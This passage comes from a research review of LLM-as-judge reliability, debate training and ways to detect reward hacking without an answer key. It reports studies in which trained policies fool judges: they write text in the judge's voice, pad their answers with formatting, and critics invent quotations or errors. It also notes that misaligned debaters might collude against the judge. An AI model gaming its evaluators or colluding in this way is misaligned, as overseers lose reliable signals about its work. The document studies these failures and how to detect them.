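The first gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler judging prompt. The last two changes are within the noise. Where the critic helped, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

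The gap in problem-solving ability did not determine which pairings benefited. On the programming problems, the pairing with the widest gap gained nothing, while one with a narrower gap gained 14 points. The critic helped when it could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could alone, and when the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairings that failed, the critic was not meaningfully more accurate than the judge, and the judge did less checking once it had a critic to read. Since both conditions were absent in the same two pairings, the study can't show how much each matters.

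This complicates the view that the capability gap sets the damage, because a stronger generator can also supply a stronger critic. The judge can then use some of the generator's extra capability, which would make p smaller in the damage formula. This benefit may not survive training. In the pairings that benefited, the judge's score ended up within about 3 points of the critic's, so a policy that learned to get errors past the critic might well get them past the judge too.

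### Judges that fall behind

A judge's accuracy depends on which model's answers it grades, but the damage formula treats the judge's ability as fixed. Singh, Xu and colleagues measured how trained judges' performance changes as generators improve in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2026). They trained judges to choose between a right and a wrong answer from the same generator. The weaker generators, mostly older models, solved 17–26% of olympiad-style mathematics problems in one attempt, and the stronger ones solved 42–50%.

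Nine judges, one for each combination of three base models and three training methods, were trained on the weaker generators' answers. All nine were 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points less accurate on the stronger generators' answers. Training new judges on those answers raised accuracy on them by 0.3 to 7.6 points. The new judges remained usable on the weaker generators' answers, scoring from 3.3 points below to 2.1 points above the old judges.

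A developer can keep training an old judge rather than start again with each generation. Singh and colleagues did this with three of the old judges, training them further on the stronger answers. Before the extra training, the judges were 1.6 to 5.5 points less accurate on stronger answers than on weaker ones. Afterwards, the drop was 0.4 to 2.9 points.

Unfamiliarity may account for some of these losses. Eight of the nine judges trained on strong answers did worse on weak answers than on strong ones, even though the weak answers did not come from stronger generators. The judges also lost as much as 10.2 points on questions they had not trained on, so changing the questions can reduce performance more than changing the generator. No generator in this study had trained against a judge, so the losses occurred before any exploitation.

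Wang's figures show a similar pattern with judges that had no special training. All four judges that graded both policies had a lower AUC on the larger policy's answers. For the small Llama judge, it was 0.697, compared with 0.762 on the smaller policy's answers.

The two accounts may be partly compatible. A stronger policy could do more damage because its mistakes are harder to tell from right answers, which lowers the judge's accuracy. If so, an analysis that uses each judge's accuracy on that same policy's answers, as Wang's does, would attribute part of the capability gap's effect to the judge's accuracy.

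### The experiment that would decide it

A decisive study would need at least four or five policies and as many judges, with every policy trained against every judge. The policies and judges would have to overlap widely in ability, so that some judges could solve far fewer problems than the policies they graded. The task would need a hidden answer key and would have to be hard enough that the best policy could still improve. A control run with the key as the reward would show how much each policy could have learned. Some judges should also be the same size but differ in accuracy, for instance because some had more training as judges. Otherwise the effect of a judge's accuracy would be hard to separate from the effect of its general ability.

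Researchers should measure each judge's accuracy twice before training, once on a common set of answers from all the policies and once on answers from the policy it will grade. If stronger policies do no more damage after controlling for accuracy on the common set, the judge account is right. If they do more damage, but the difference disappears after controlling for accuracy on the policy's own answers, the gap works by making the judge less accurate, and a developer could detect the problem by retesting the judge on each new policy's answers. If the difference remains, stronger policies are finding errors that this test misses. The strict gap account would also require the policy's ability to matter as much as the judge's.

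Wang's whole study took about 67 hours of computing on a single A100 processor or the equivalent. A study with larger models and a full grid of pairings would need many times more computing, but a well-funded laboratory could still afford it.

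## Whether an opposing critic keeps a fixed judge accurate

A critic helped weaker judges in three of Elasky and colleagues' five pairings, but no model was being trained against those judges. In debate training, the judge stays frozen while the generator and the opposing critic are both trained to persuade it. If the generator finds a new way to fool the judge, training rewards the critic for exposing it, so the verdicts might stay accurate even though the judge never changes.

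### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a zero-sum game in which two models answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A person decides which model gave the most true and useful information. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as a hypothesis to test.

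The clearest illustration is counting primes. Suppose a model claims there are 80,000 primes below a million (there are 78,498). It must also say how many lie in each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one half is wrong too, so the opponent points to that half and the model has to split it again. After about 20 splits, the dispute is down to a single number. The judge only has to check that the sums add up and test whether that number is prime.

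In complexity theory, a judge with limited time who checks a single written answer can settle problems in the class NP. A judge who watches a perfectly played debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, a probably much larger class that covers whatever a computer can solve with limited memory. Irving and colleagues offer this only as an analogy. Perfect play requires an opponent that always knows which half of an argument is wrong, and an opponent facing an obfuscated argument doesn't know this.

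The debates are meant for training. Once a model has learned that false answers lose, a developer can use its first answer without running a debate. Success therefore depends on how good the generator's answers are, and the judge's accuracy matters only as a means of improving them.

In an early training experiment, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*) measured how accurately language-model judges answered reading-comprehension questions about long texts. The judges were more accurate when they read debates between models trained to win. Training a single model to persuade the judge, with no opponent, did not improve accuracy. But the debaters had to defend a wrong answer half the time, so the training could not teach them to choose right ones.

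### A critic that earns what the generator loses

Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, let the generator choose its own answer. Their policy was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and their frozen judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. The judge could solve about 66% of them by itself. The policy's accuracy started slightly lower but soon exceeded the judge's.

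The same policy played both roles, with different prompts. As generator, it wrote a solution ending in a final answer. As critic, it read the solution and wrote a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. It could reason privately before writing either one. The judge then read the question, the solution and the critique, without an answer key, and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If r is the share of votes in the generator's favour, then

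generator's reward = r

critic's reward = 1 − r

A generator that won six of eight votes received a reward of 0.75, and the critic received 0.25. Critics received a penalty for exceeding the word limit. For comparison, Kenton and colleagues trained a baseline with the same judge but no critic, and another policy with rewards based on the answer key.

They tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which compares its verdicts with the answer key:

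MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √( (TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN) )

TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong answers the judge accepts, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and right answers it rejects. A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth has an MCC of 0. In this report's first worked example, the judge's MCC fell from 0.53 to 0.07 after the generator turned every muddled answer into a fluent mistake. MCC also falls if a judge starts rejecting right answers, which matters here.

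### What the critic changed

Without a critic, the judge's MCC declined steadily as reward rose, and accuracy on new problems peaked and then fell. The generator had learned to write passages in the voice of the judge or of an opponent. About 90% of its solutions contained such passages 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by the 60% mark. The judge's own evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

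With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer. Accuracy rose more slowly, reached a slightly higher level and stayed there.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 0.7263 | 0.7174 |
| Judge with a critic | 0.7474 | 0.7369 |
| Answer key | 0.7730 | 0.7585 |

Kenton and colleagues summarize this as the share of the gap between the judge and the answer key that the critic closed:

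(0.7474 − 0.7263) / (0.7730 − 0.7263) = 0.0211 / 0.0467 ≈ 45%

The estimate that debate closes 45% of the gap is less certain than the 2.1-percentage-point gain behind it, because the top of the gap comes from a single run. If that run's true peak were 0.7585, the lower end of its interval, the same gain would close 66% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87%, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

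Comparing peaks also makes the baseline look better than it would in practice, since a developer without an answer key would probably train it past its peak. With the critic, stopping late did little harm. This is the more useful result, and the baseline's steady decline across three random seeds makes it fairly convincing.

Slower training may partly explain why the debate policy took longer to fool the judge. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter for the debate runs to keep them stable, and only half of each batch trained the generator's solutions. Slower training can't be the full explanation, because the debate policy also reached a higher peak than the baseline. Training a baseline at the lower rate would show how much of the delay is due to the critic.

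In a further experiment with only a fifth of the training problems, the policy trained with the answer key did much worse on new problems, while the policy trained with the judge lost less of its reward on them. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the ability to convince a judge generalizes more easily than the ability to solve mathematics, since a judge's weaknesses may be the same on every problem. This fits Yue and Vance's finding that habits of style, unlike knowledge of individual answers, spread to new questions.

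### Whether the two sides go round in circles

A stable win rate can mean that both sides are improving at the same speed, or that they are cycling through old tricks, as in the k-flaw game. Irving and colleagues worried about a version of this cycling in which models learn to be honest, forget how to answer dishonest opponents, and then lose to them.

Kenton and colleagues matched generators and critics from points in the run 5% of training apart. Later generators won more often against the same critic for about the first 40% of training, and later critics did better against the same generator for about the first 25%. After those points, neither side improved consistently, and there was no clear cycling. Comparing points so close together could miss a slow cycle, but a harmful one is unlikely because the judge's accuracy stays level for the rest of the run.

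To test whether the critic had stopped improving early because it had run out of ability, Kenton and colleagues trained critics against a fixed generator, using the answer key. One critic was rewarded for classifying each solution correctly, and it learned to do this reasonably well. Another was rewarded only for bringing the frozen judge to the correct verdict, and it improved slowly. Their rewards aren't directly comparable, but the contrast suggests that the policy can recognize many wrong solutions but can't get the judge to reject them. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge's votes are too noisy to learn from, or that the judge sticks too closely to its initial assessment. In either case, a better critic would not help much until the judge became easier to persuade of the truth.

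### A rebuttal for a weaker judge

The weakened judge had its reasoning turned off and had to respond in fewer than 50 words, which made it unlikely to solve the problems by itself. Kenton and colleagues also tried it with a longer debate, in which the generator could answer the critique. Both MCC and the generator's accuracy were lowest in the single-player baseline, higher with a critique, and highest with a critique and a rebuttal. The rebuttal brought accuracy close to what the normal judge achieved with a critique alone. With the normal judge, preliminary runs showed no benefit from a rebuttal.

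This is some support for the original idea, since a judge that can't solve the problem needs the debate more. So although further rounds added nothing in Elasky and colleagues' tests, they may still be useful in training. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about those tests, leaves that possibility open.

The extra turn improved the judge's verdicts, but the transcripts are less encouraging than the curves. Against the weakened judge, the critic routinely invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the generator had misread the problem. The generator's rebuttals used bold type, capital letters and accusations.

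### Prompts that tell the models to mislead

In another test, the prompt told the generator to give a wrong final answer. Its early solutions complied, and one included the line "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Training soon overrode the prompt, and the generator's accuracy peaked at about the usual level with and without a critic. The critic still helped keep the judge accurate. When Kenton and colleagues also told the critic to mislead the weakened judge, the generator's accuracy again peaked at a similar level, but the judge's verdicts were worse because the critic kept inventing errors.

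The reward just as easily overrode the default prompt, which asked the critic to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. Confirming a solution earns the critic almost nothing when the judge agrees, so by late in training the critic rarely conceded. It behaved the same way as a critic prompted to make the strongest case against the solution.

A prompt is therefore a mild test of misalignment, because a model can easily unlearn the prompted behavior when right answers earn more reward, while a model that had acquired dishonest habits in earlier training might keep them. Kenton and colleagues also point out that debate gives an accurate signal only if both models are trying to win. Two models that were already misaligned could cooperate to fool the judge, so debate has to start from models that don't cooperate in this way.

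### When the critic exploits the judge

The main difficulty arose before the successful runs, in preliminary experiments without word limits. Critiques grew much longer, and the critic won on almost every problem because length swayed the judge. The generator's accuracy then collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think debate training leads to this by default with current models, unless something restrains the players.

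The critic has an advantage because it sees the solution before it writes, while the generator has to prepare for any objection. Kenton and colleagues accept some of this advantage. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who makes the strongest case whatever the facts, and they keep only the generator's first answer, so a lying critic does no direct harm. A solution that has to survive an unfair attack may end up clearer and better supported.

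But this works only while the judge accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. Suppose a bluffing critic gets the judge to reject most answers, so that it accepts 20% of right ones and 5% of wrong ones. The judge is now inaccurate, but a right answer is still four times as likely to earn reward, so training should still push the generator toward right answers. If the critic bluffs so well that the judge rejects everything, every answer earns the same reward and the generator learns nothing from the judge. Since the same weights also play the critic, training may then mostly be practice at bluffing.

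A word limit is a crude remedy because it removes length as a cue for the judge but also leaves the critic less room to explain a subtle error. At 150 words the critic was already becoming more aggressive and sometimes dominated the game, although accuracy held up. The limit also depends on someone having noticed that this judge overrated length. A critic trained for longer, or against another judge, could learn to exploit a different weakness within 50 words.

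Other simple changes did worse than the baseline. Asking the judge to pick the better of two solutions led to faster hacking, and making the generator write in short numbered steps lowered the peak and led to a steeper decline. In preliminary runs, frozen critics did no better than no critic. Kenton and colleagues take this to mean that the critic has to train along with the generator. Their post also proposes that strong optimization will exploit any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something in the training prevents it. This is close to the pessimistic view of fixed critics, but the post proposes debate as a solution.

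### Better proposals, worse verdicts

In another set of debate-training runs in 2026, which Kenton and colleagues discuss as concurrent work, the judge was much less reliable by the end. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was both the generator and the critic on the harder problems in MATH, a collection of competition questions, and Llama 3.1 8B was the judge. The generator's accuracy rose under every reward, least with the judge alone, more with debate, and most with the answer key.

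Meanwhile, in the version with four turns, the judge's agreement with the answer key dropped sharply after about 50 steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong language, often by calling it incomplete. It also learned to say in its first turn that the solution seemed correct and then attack it in its second, when the generator could no longer reply. When the Qwen model itself served as the judge, the same thing happened more slowly, and the accuracy curves for the different rewards were no longer clearly separate.

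The ranking of the rewards is tentative because these results come from one random seed and the researchers had put more work into the debate prompts than into the baseline prompts. The example of the bluffing critic predicts the combination of rising accuracy and falling agreement, as long as the judge rejects wrong solutions even more often than right ones. Rejecting a right solution wastes a good answer but doesn't reinforce a bad one, as accepting a wrong solution would. It is unclear how long the combination would have lasted, since the critic was still getting better at winning.

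### Choosing among fixed solutions

In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment studied debate using best-of-N selection in place of training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, which took about 52,500 model calls per question. A Qwen judge with 35 billion parameters gave a one-word verdict on each debate, and the strength of its "yes" was the score. Choosing the solution with the highest score optimizes the generator, and choosing the critique that lowers the score most optimizes the critic. The amount of optimization applied to each can be varied separately, which is hard to do in reinforcement learning.

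The 28 questions came from LiveCodeBench (programming problems), miniF2F (theorems to prove in the language Lean) and ARC-AGI-1 (grid puzzles). Sonnet's success rate on each question was usually between 5% and 60%, which left room for improvement. With the judge alone, stronger selection lowered the accuracy of the chosen programs and proofs but raised accuracy on the puzzles by about 20 points. Adding one ordinary critique removed the decline.

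Optimizing the critic then added almost nothing. One of the researchers reported in a follow-up comment that averaging the judge's score over several critiques helped a lot, while picking the most damaging critique made little further difference, except in the programming debates with rebuttals. Rebuttals raised accuracy on programs and puzzles but lowered it on proofs.

In one of Arcadia Alignment's examples, a stronger critique led the judge to reject a wrong solution, but the judge missed an error in the critique. The task was to find how many random steps it takes, on average, to visit every point of a network. A generator had guessed a formula from a single sample case. For a hub with two neighbours, the formula gives 6. A weak critique also calculated 6, and the judge leaned toward acceptance with a score of 0.59. A strong critique calculated 4 and called this a counterexample, and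 the judge's score dropped to 0. The right answer is 5, because it takes one step to reach a neighbour, one to return, and an average of three more to reach the other neighbour. The formula does fail in this case, but the strong critique's figure was also wrong. A similar error could have led the judge to reject a correct solution.

### People as judges

Irving and colleagues intended the judges to be human. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared human judges with language models. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true statement about a scientific or technological development, such as supersonic aircraft, and another copy defended a false one. The judges chose a statement before and after reading the debate. The table shows how often they chose the true one, with the AI judges given no instructions about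 what to believe.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People without expertise | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. People who instead questioned a single model defending one of the statements did not improve, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

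The paper's title overstates its results. Most of the AI judges already had the relevant knowledge, so a debate could add little, whereas the people started below chance and finished only moderately above it. When Carro and colleagues told AI judges to hold a general belief about each topic, which was false in half the cases, the judges' accuracy started near 50%. Debate then raised it by about 10 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 7 for GPT-4o but hardly changed it for Claude Sonnet 4, so the effect evidently depends on the judge. Combining judges helped people more than models. With votes weighted by confidence, groups of people went from 45.8% to 65.3% accuracy, while expanding AI panels from three judges to seven brought no reliable gain.

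Human judges also have weaknesses that a trained debater could find. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge AI debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical device such as jargon, padding or a logical fallacy. These devices moved verdicts toward the side using them by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not that side was right. Speaking order mattered more, with judges right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second.

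Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one AI judge, so the average device may be less effective than those in their sample. But nobody had optimized these debates against people. Training a debater on thousands of human verdicts would reward it for finding the devices that work best, much as Kenton and colleagues' critic learned to use length.

### Why the results differ

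In all three optimization experiments, a critic improves the generator's answers, at least when the judge is weak. The results conflict on whether the judge stays accurate and whether the critic has to be trained.

| | Kenton and colleagues | Llama-judge runs | Arcadia Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Contest mathematics | Harder MATH problems | Programs, proofs, puzzles |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with reasoning | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen, one-word verdict |
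| Critic's space | 50 to 150 words | Up to 768 tokens | One to three paragraphs |
| Optimization | Reinforcement learning of both roles | Reinforcement learning of both roles | Best-of-N for either role |

The most likely explanations for the judge's accuracy are its strength and the word limit on critiques. Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge also lost accuracy faster, and its critic bluffed much like the one in the Llama-judge runs. The judge was also less accurate in their experiments without a word limit. Speaking last probably helped the critic in the Llama-judge runs, but it can't be decisive, because the critic also spoke last in Kenton and colleagues' main experiment, where the judge stayed accurate.

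Kenton and colleagues emphasize another difference, which is how much the policy still had to learn. The Qwen model could already solve most of the MATH problems, and they think this is why the researchers limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. Saturation matters because of the way the critic earns its reward. If the judge is always right, then

critic's average reward = 1 − generator's accuracy

When the generator is right 70% of the time, an honest critic can get an average reward of at most 0.30. At 95%, the limit is 0.05, and any further reward has to come from getting the judge to reject correct answers. On an easy task, the critic can therefore gain much more by inventing errors than by finding them. The token limit may have made this worse, since a solution cut short is easier to call incomplete. The incentive to invent errors would also grow on a hard task as debate training improved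 the generator. Kenton and colleagues' generator levelled off at about 75%, before this incentive could become severe.

The disagreement over frozen critics has more to do with the method. In Arcadia Alignment's experiments, the generator could only choose among solutions it had already written. Choosing the best of 20 moves it only about 2 nats from its starting point, by the best-of-N formula given earlier. It could not learn a trick on one question and use it on the next, and an ordinary critique was enough to expose its mistakes. Reinforcement learning gives the generator time to learn what a frozen critic overlooks. Retraining the critic also helped somewhat in Wu and colleagues' experiments, but there the outside validator kept the critic from winning with false objections.

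Both findings could therefore be right. A prompted critic may be enough for light optimization but fail under heavier optimization, which Arcadia Alignment suggests as a possible reason for its result. The evidence on the other side is still limited, because Kenton and colleagues' runs with frozen critics were preliminary.

Carro and colleagues' mixed results for AI judges conflict less with Kenton and colleagues' results than the title suggests. Carro and colleagues measured whether reading a debate makes a judge more accurate. In debate training, a critic can be valuable even if it doesn't. Kenton and colleagues' judge was reasonably accurate at the start with or without a critic, and the two runs diverged only as the generator learned to deceive the judge that had no critic.

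## How exploitation can be noticed without an answer key

Kenton and colleagues could see their judge losing accuracy because they had kept an answer key. Without one, they would have seen little more than a rising reward. When a judge either accepts or rejects each output, the average reward is its acceptance rate, which includes wrong answers it accepted as well as right ones.

Suppose the share of outputs the judge accepts rises from 50% to 70%. At the start, 40% of outputs were accepted right answers and 10% were accepted errors. If accepted right answers rose to 60% and accepted errors stayed at 10%, the policy improved. If accepted right answers fell to 30% and accepted errors rose to 40%, it got worse. The reward curve is the same in both cases, so telling them apart takes information that the judge's verdicts don't contain.

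### What the training record can't settle

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove that better logging does not solve this problem when a fixed verifier accepts every right answer and some wrong ones. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check supplies the reward.

Suppose the verifier accepts answers A and B, and consider two possible worlds, one where only A is right and one where only B is right. The verifier's verdicts are the same in both, so the policy receives the same rewards and the whole training record is identical, including every probability and gradient. A monitor that uses only this record must therefore reach the same conclusion about which answer is wrong in both worlds, and it will be mistaken in at least one. It also can't detect whether the verifier has accepted any wrong answers, because the record would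 be the same if A and B were both right.

The same argument applies to attempted fixes. Making B less likely is right in the first world but wrong in the second, so no rule based on the record alone can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also losing right answers. This includes the KL penalty and gradient regularization, though either may still work on a particular task, as gradient regularization did in Ackermann and colleagues' experiments.

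Early gains in accuracy don't guarantee later ones either. In a simulation by Moya and colleagues, accuracy kept improving when errors made up 10% of the accepted answers at the start. At 30%, accuracy rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. Accepted errors influence the policy in proportion to their share of the rewards, so as that share grows, it can grow further.

Reading the logs can reveal exploitation to the extent that the reader knows something about the task. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers the case where any accepted answer could be right or wrong. A reader who knows that self-praise doesn't improve medical advice can eliminate many of those possibilities.

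### Finding a planted bias in the logs

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how far this can go. In rubric-based training, a judge scores each output against a rubric. They model its score as

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

Noise in the critic's scores averages out over many outputs, but bias doesn't. Reward hacking raises the average bias while average true quality stays flat or falls.

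Nobody can observe the three parts separately in an ordinary run, so the researchers deliberately added a bias to the reward. One copy of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model scored each output against the rubric. A second copy checked for a chosen feature, which added 0.5 to the reward if present. The feature was particular words, a set format, phrases of blessing, or praise for the answer itself. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy with each bias on two datasets, VerInstruct (following instructions) and HealthBench (medical questions).

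Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. The exceptions were blessing phrases on VerInstruct and the set format on HealthBench, perhaps because the policy rarely wrote them there. The timing ranged from step 68 to step 478. Features that tended to accompany good answers early in training generally spread sooner, as expected from Soubki and colleagues' account of traits that spread alongside the reward.

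Training on VerInstruct with the self-praise bias caused damage that showed up on only some tests. The policy's score fell from 31.7 to 23.7 on IFBench, a set of instructions with checkable results, but went from 10.3 to 10.5 on Arena-Hard, where a model compares answers. A developer whose real task has no answer key can still test the policy on a few similar tasks that have one, although this helps only if the damage spreads to them.

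The researchers then built a detector, a language-model agent that could see the prompts, outputs, rubrics and total scores but not the separate bias bonus. It compared early outputs with late ones, guessed what the policy had learned to exploit, measured how common that feature was at different steps, and narrowed down when it began to rise sharply. For comparison, a simpler monitor read the outputs from each step separately.

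| Dataset | Planted bias | Step when hacking began | Agent's estimate | Simple monitor's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 482 | 332 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 | 132 | 169 |
| VerInstruct | Set format | 301 | 383 | 283 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 454 | Not detected |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 | 86 | Not detected |
| HealthBench | Blessing phrases | 68 | 75 | Not detected |

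The agent found the hacking in all six runs, and its estimates of when the hacking started were off by 20 steps on average. Its largest error, on the set format, is partly due to how the start is defined. The start is the first step at which both the bonus and the feature's frequency pass certain thresholds, and other reasonable thresholds put it anywhere from step 301 to step 443 in that run. General-purpose coding agents also found the hacking in all six runs but dated its start less accurately.

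These are good results on a fairly easy version of the problem. Each run had one planted bias, tied to a feature that a program or a reader can count, whereas a real judge has many biases mixed together. The comparison also includes only runs with hacking, so it doesn't show how often the agent raises false alarms. And the agent works backward from late outputs to early ones, so although it dated the start of the hacking to step 482, it might not have raised the alarm at that step in a live run.

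Comparison over time seems to matter. *BenchShield* (2026) tested whether a model could tell from a single transcript if an AI agent had cheated on a benchmark. The model was right 36.4% of the time. By majority vote over three attempts, it missed 65% of the cheating and flagged 62.5% of the honest runs. The transcript showed what the agent had tried, but determining whether the attempt had affected the score required the grader's code and records.

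Many developers would use a stronger judge as a stand-in for the truth, but this fails if the stronger judge shares the weaker one's errors, as it did in Liu and colleagues' experiments. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a panel of stronger models and acknowledges the same risk. It also proposes a diagnostic, the "self-internalization gap", that needs no verifier and tracked the panel's scores. The study also made a simpler check by asking about qualities outside the rubric. Even with a strong verifier, training made answers more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

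### Changing how an answer looks

If a judge rewards appearance, changing an answer's appearance while keeping its content should change the score. Jinyan Su applied this test to a case found by accident, described in the blog post *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026). Su was training each of four models on four mixtures of rewards, and one of the 16 runs looked wrong. In that run, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was learning to answer HotpotQA questions, with GPT-4o as the judge. Around step 400, its judged accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions it had not trained on, rose suddenly from about 5% to about 95%.

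The new questions offered no protection because GPT-4o judged those too. It also had the reference answers, so it didn't have to guess what was right.

Su first searched the model's answers for the reference answer or its main words. At the end of training, GPT-4o accepted 31.3% of the answers to a fixed sample of 150 questions, or about 47 answers, but about 40 of those did not contain the reference. Only 6.7% of all the answers contained it. (The post's summary gives 6.7% as a share of the accepted answers, but its table shows that it is a share of all answers.) Before training, 8% of the model's answers had contained the reference, so the model had learned no new facts.

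Su then had GPT-4o judge the same answers five more times. The acceptance rate stayed between 32% and 34%, and at least 95% of answers got the same verdict every time. This ruled out noise but not a consistent bias, which would also produce stable verdicts.

The answers had become longer, with headings, bullet points, bold type and sections titled "Key context" that the model had made up. To test whether this style raised GPT-4o's ratings, Su had two models add such formatting to existing answers, then had GPT-4o judge the reformatted answers.

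| Benchmark | Who added the formatting | Untrained model | Suspect model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | GPT-4o | 5.3% → 17.3% | 31.3% → 41.3% |
| HotpotQA | GPT-4o | 24.0% → 31.3% | 50.7% → 46.7% |
| SimpleQA | A second model | 5.3% → 20.0% | 31.3% → 30.0% |
| HotpotQA | A second model | 24.0% → 36.0% | 50.7% → 45.3% |

The untrained model gained in every case. The suspect model did worse in three of the four, which makes sense if it already had the full benefit of its formatting. In the first row, it gained almost as much as the untrained model. A model that reformats an answer might also correct it, and the post doesn't report whether the new versions contained the reference more often.

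The gains also show that GPT-4o was vulnerable to this trick from the start, whether or not a policy is exploiting it. Stripping the formatting from the suspect model's answers would have tested for exploitation more directly. If the score had dropped back to about 5%, the formatting would have accounted for nearly all of the gain.

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) developed a general version of this method in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*. Their test changes features such as formatting without changing the meaning, and treats a large change in score as a sign of gaming. On language-model tasks, its precision was 74.2% and its recall was 78.6%, so about a quarter of its alarms were false and it missed about a fifth of the real cases.

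The test's precision depends on how common gaming is. If half of the test cases had involved gaming, these figures would mean that the test flags 27% of honest outputs. In a run where only 5% of outputs involve gaming, 87% of the outputs it flags would then be honest. The test would still be useful for comparing checkpoints, since a jump in the number of flags can indicate more gaming even when most flags are wrong.

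All such tests assume that the developer knows which changes should not affect quality. This is easy to judge for formatting. But the wrong total in Wang's example of the children's drawings is an error of content, so no change in presentation would expose it.

After this episode, Su switched to a judge with a much shorter prompt and has seen no further reward hacking. But the new judge is also used for evaluation, so slow exploitation could look like progress.

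### Correcting the judge's score with a few labels

A small set of expert labels can do more than confirm a suspicion. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses one to estimate the judge's error rates and then corrects its verdicts on a much larger set of outputs. The correction rearranges the earlier formula for the pass rate, where TPR and FPR are the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates:

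true accuracy = (acceptance rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

The judge in the earlier example accepted 95% of right answers, 30% of wrong ones and 43% of all answers. The formula gives (0.43 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30), or 20%, which was the generator's true accuracy.

The correction can mislead if it uses old error rates. Once the generator had learned to write fluent mistakes, the judge accepted 91% of its answers, though only 20% were correct, the same as before. The judge's false positive rate had risen from 30% to 90%, but nobody had measured it again. With the original error rates, the formula gives 0.61 / 0.65, or 94%, which seems to confirm the improvement.

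New labels would fix this in principle. With the current FPR of 90%, the formula gives 0.01 / 0.05, or 20% again. But TPR and FPR are now so close that a small error in either changes the answer a lot. If the labels put the FPR at 88% instead of 90%, the formula gives 43%. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that a small difference between TPR and FPR magnifies every source of uncertainty, and that running the judge on more outputs can't remove the part that comes from having few human labels. The method is therefore least precise when exploitation is worst, and at that point it is simpler to use the experts' labels directly and ignore the judge.

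The labels must also be ones that nobody has used to tune the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a judge that rated code quality from 1 to 5 while another model repeatedly rewrote the judge's instructions. Its ratings eventually exactly matched the reference on 80% of the 15 code directories used for tuning, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54. If the full set includes the 15, the judge matched the reference on about 41% of the other 39.

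Overfitting is probably not the only reason for the drop. Senior engineers had scored only 15 of the directories, apparently the same ones, and a model tuned to imitate their scores had labelled the other 39. The comparison therefore also switches from human labels to a model's. No policy was being trained against this judge, so the drop shows that a judge can look far more reliable than it is before any exploitation begins.

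### The cost of an audit

The most dependable signal is to have experts check a random sample of accepted outputs at several checkpoints. Suppose 10% of accepted outputs are wrong at the first checkpoint, and the developer wants to notice if this rises to 20%. The number to check at each checkpoint is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.10 and p₂ is 0.20. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing a real rise. The result is 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 196, or about 200 outputs per checkpoint.

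The cost depends mostly on how small a change the developer needs to catch.

| Rise in the share of accepted outputs that are wrong | Outputs to check per checkpoint |
|---|---|
| 10% to 30% | About 60 |
| 10% to 20% | About 200 |
| 10% to 15% | About 680 |
| 10% to 12% | About 3,800 |

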